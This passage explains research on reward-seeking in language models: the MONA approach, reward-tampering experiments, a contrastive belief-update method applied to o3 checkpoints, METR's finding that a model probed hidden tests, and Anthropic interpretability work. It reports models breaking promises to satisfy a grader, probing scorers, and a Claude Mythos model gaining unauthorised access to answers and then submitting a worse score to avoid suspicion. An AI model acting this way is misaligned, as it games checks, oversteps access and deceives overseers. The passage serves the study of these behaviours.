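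Farquhar and colleagues' theorem uses the same kind of causal diagram as earlier work on reward tampering. It shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but may still have an incentive to manipulate the current approval. MONA therefore does not stop a model from flattering its overseer in a single answer. It may also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems.

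### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In 2024, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed cheating, to see whether they would go on to tamper with their own reward. They did so very rarely. Turner cites the rate, eight cases in 33,000 trials (about 0.02%), as support for his view. The experiment showed that training on milder cheating can lead models to tamper with their reward, but not that models generally seek it.

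Most models have no chance to edit their reward, so counting such edits can miss a model that tries to satisfy its grader. Ordinary behaviour is not much help either, because a model that tries to satisfy its users and one that tries to satisfy its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing the model's beliefs.

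They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. With $R$ for the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

A large positive difference means the model follows the grader. The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what users like, because a model might otherwise assume these are the same. Models sometimes recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test, and training the belief into the model avoids this problem. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority.

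They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
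|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate $R$, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, make differences near 0% and 100% easier to compare. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferred style, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little.

This is the strongest evidence here of a system seeking reward, at least in the broad sense that its beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its actions. When the late copy believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, which is close to the choice in Turner's definition. But Turner's test requires the system to try to influence the signal, and the copy did not. The method also can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such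 as avoiding further changes to itself.

The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early copy break far fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The results come from a model without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 would behave.

Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. Training a model to game specifications may also make it seek reward, although the two behaviours are different.

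### Learning how the scorer works

Similar behaviour appears outside experiments designed to find it. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, the model used some of its intermediate submissions to obtain information about the hidden tests, so it was actively investigating its scorer rather than stumbling on a flaw. This still counts as exploiting the measure, because learning what the tests check would help a model pass them whether or not it cares about reward itself.

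Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they represent the grader. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was contributing to its score.

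In another case from Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that only maximised its score on that task would have submitted the perfect answers. Giving up part of the score to avoid detection makes sense if the model expected a person to look at the result and act on it.
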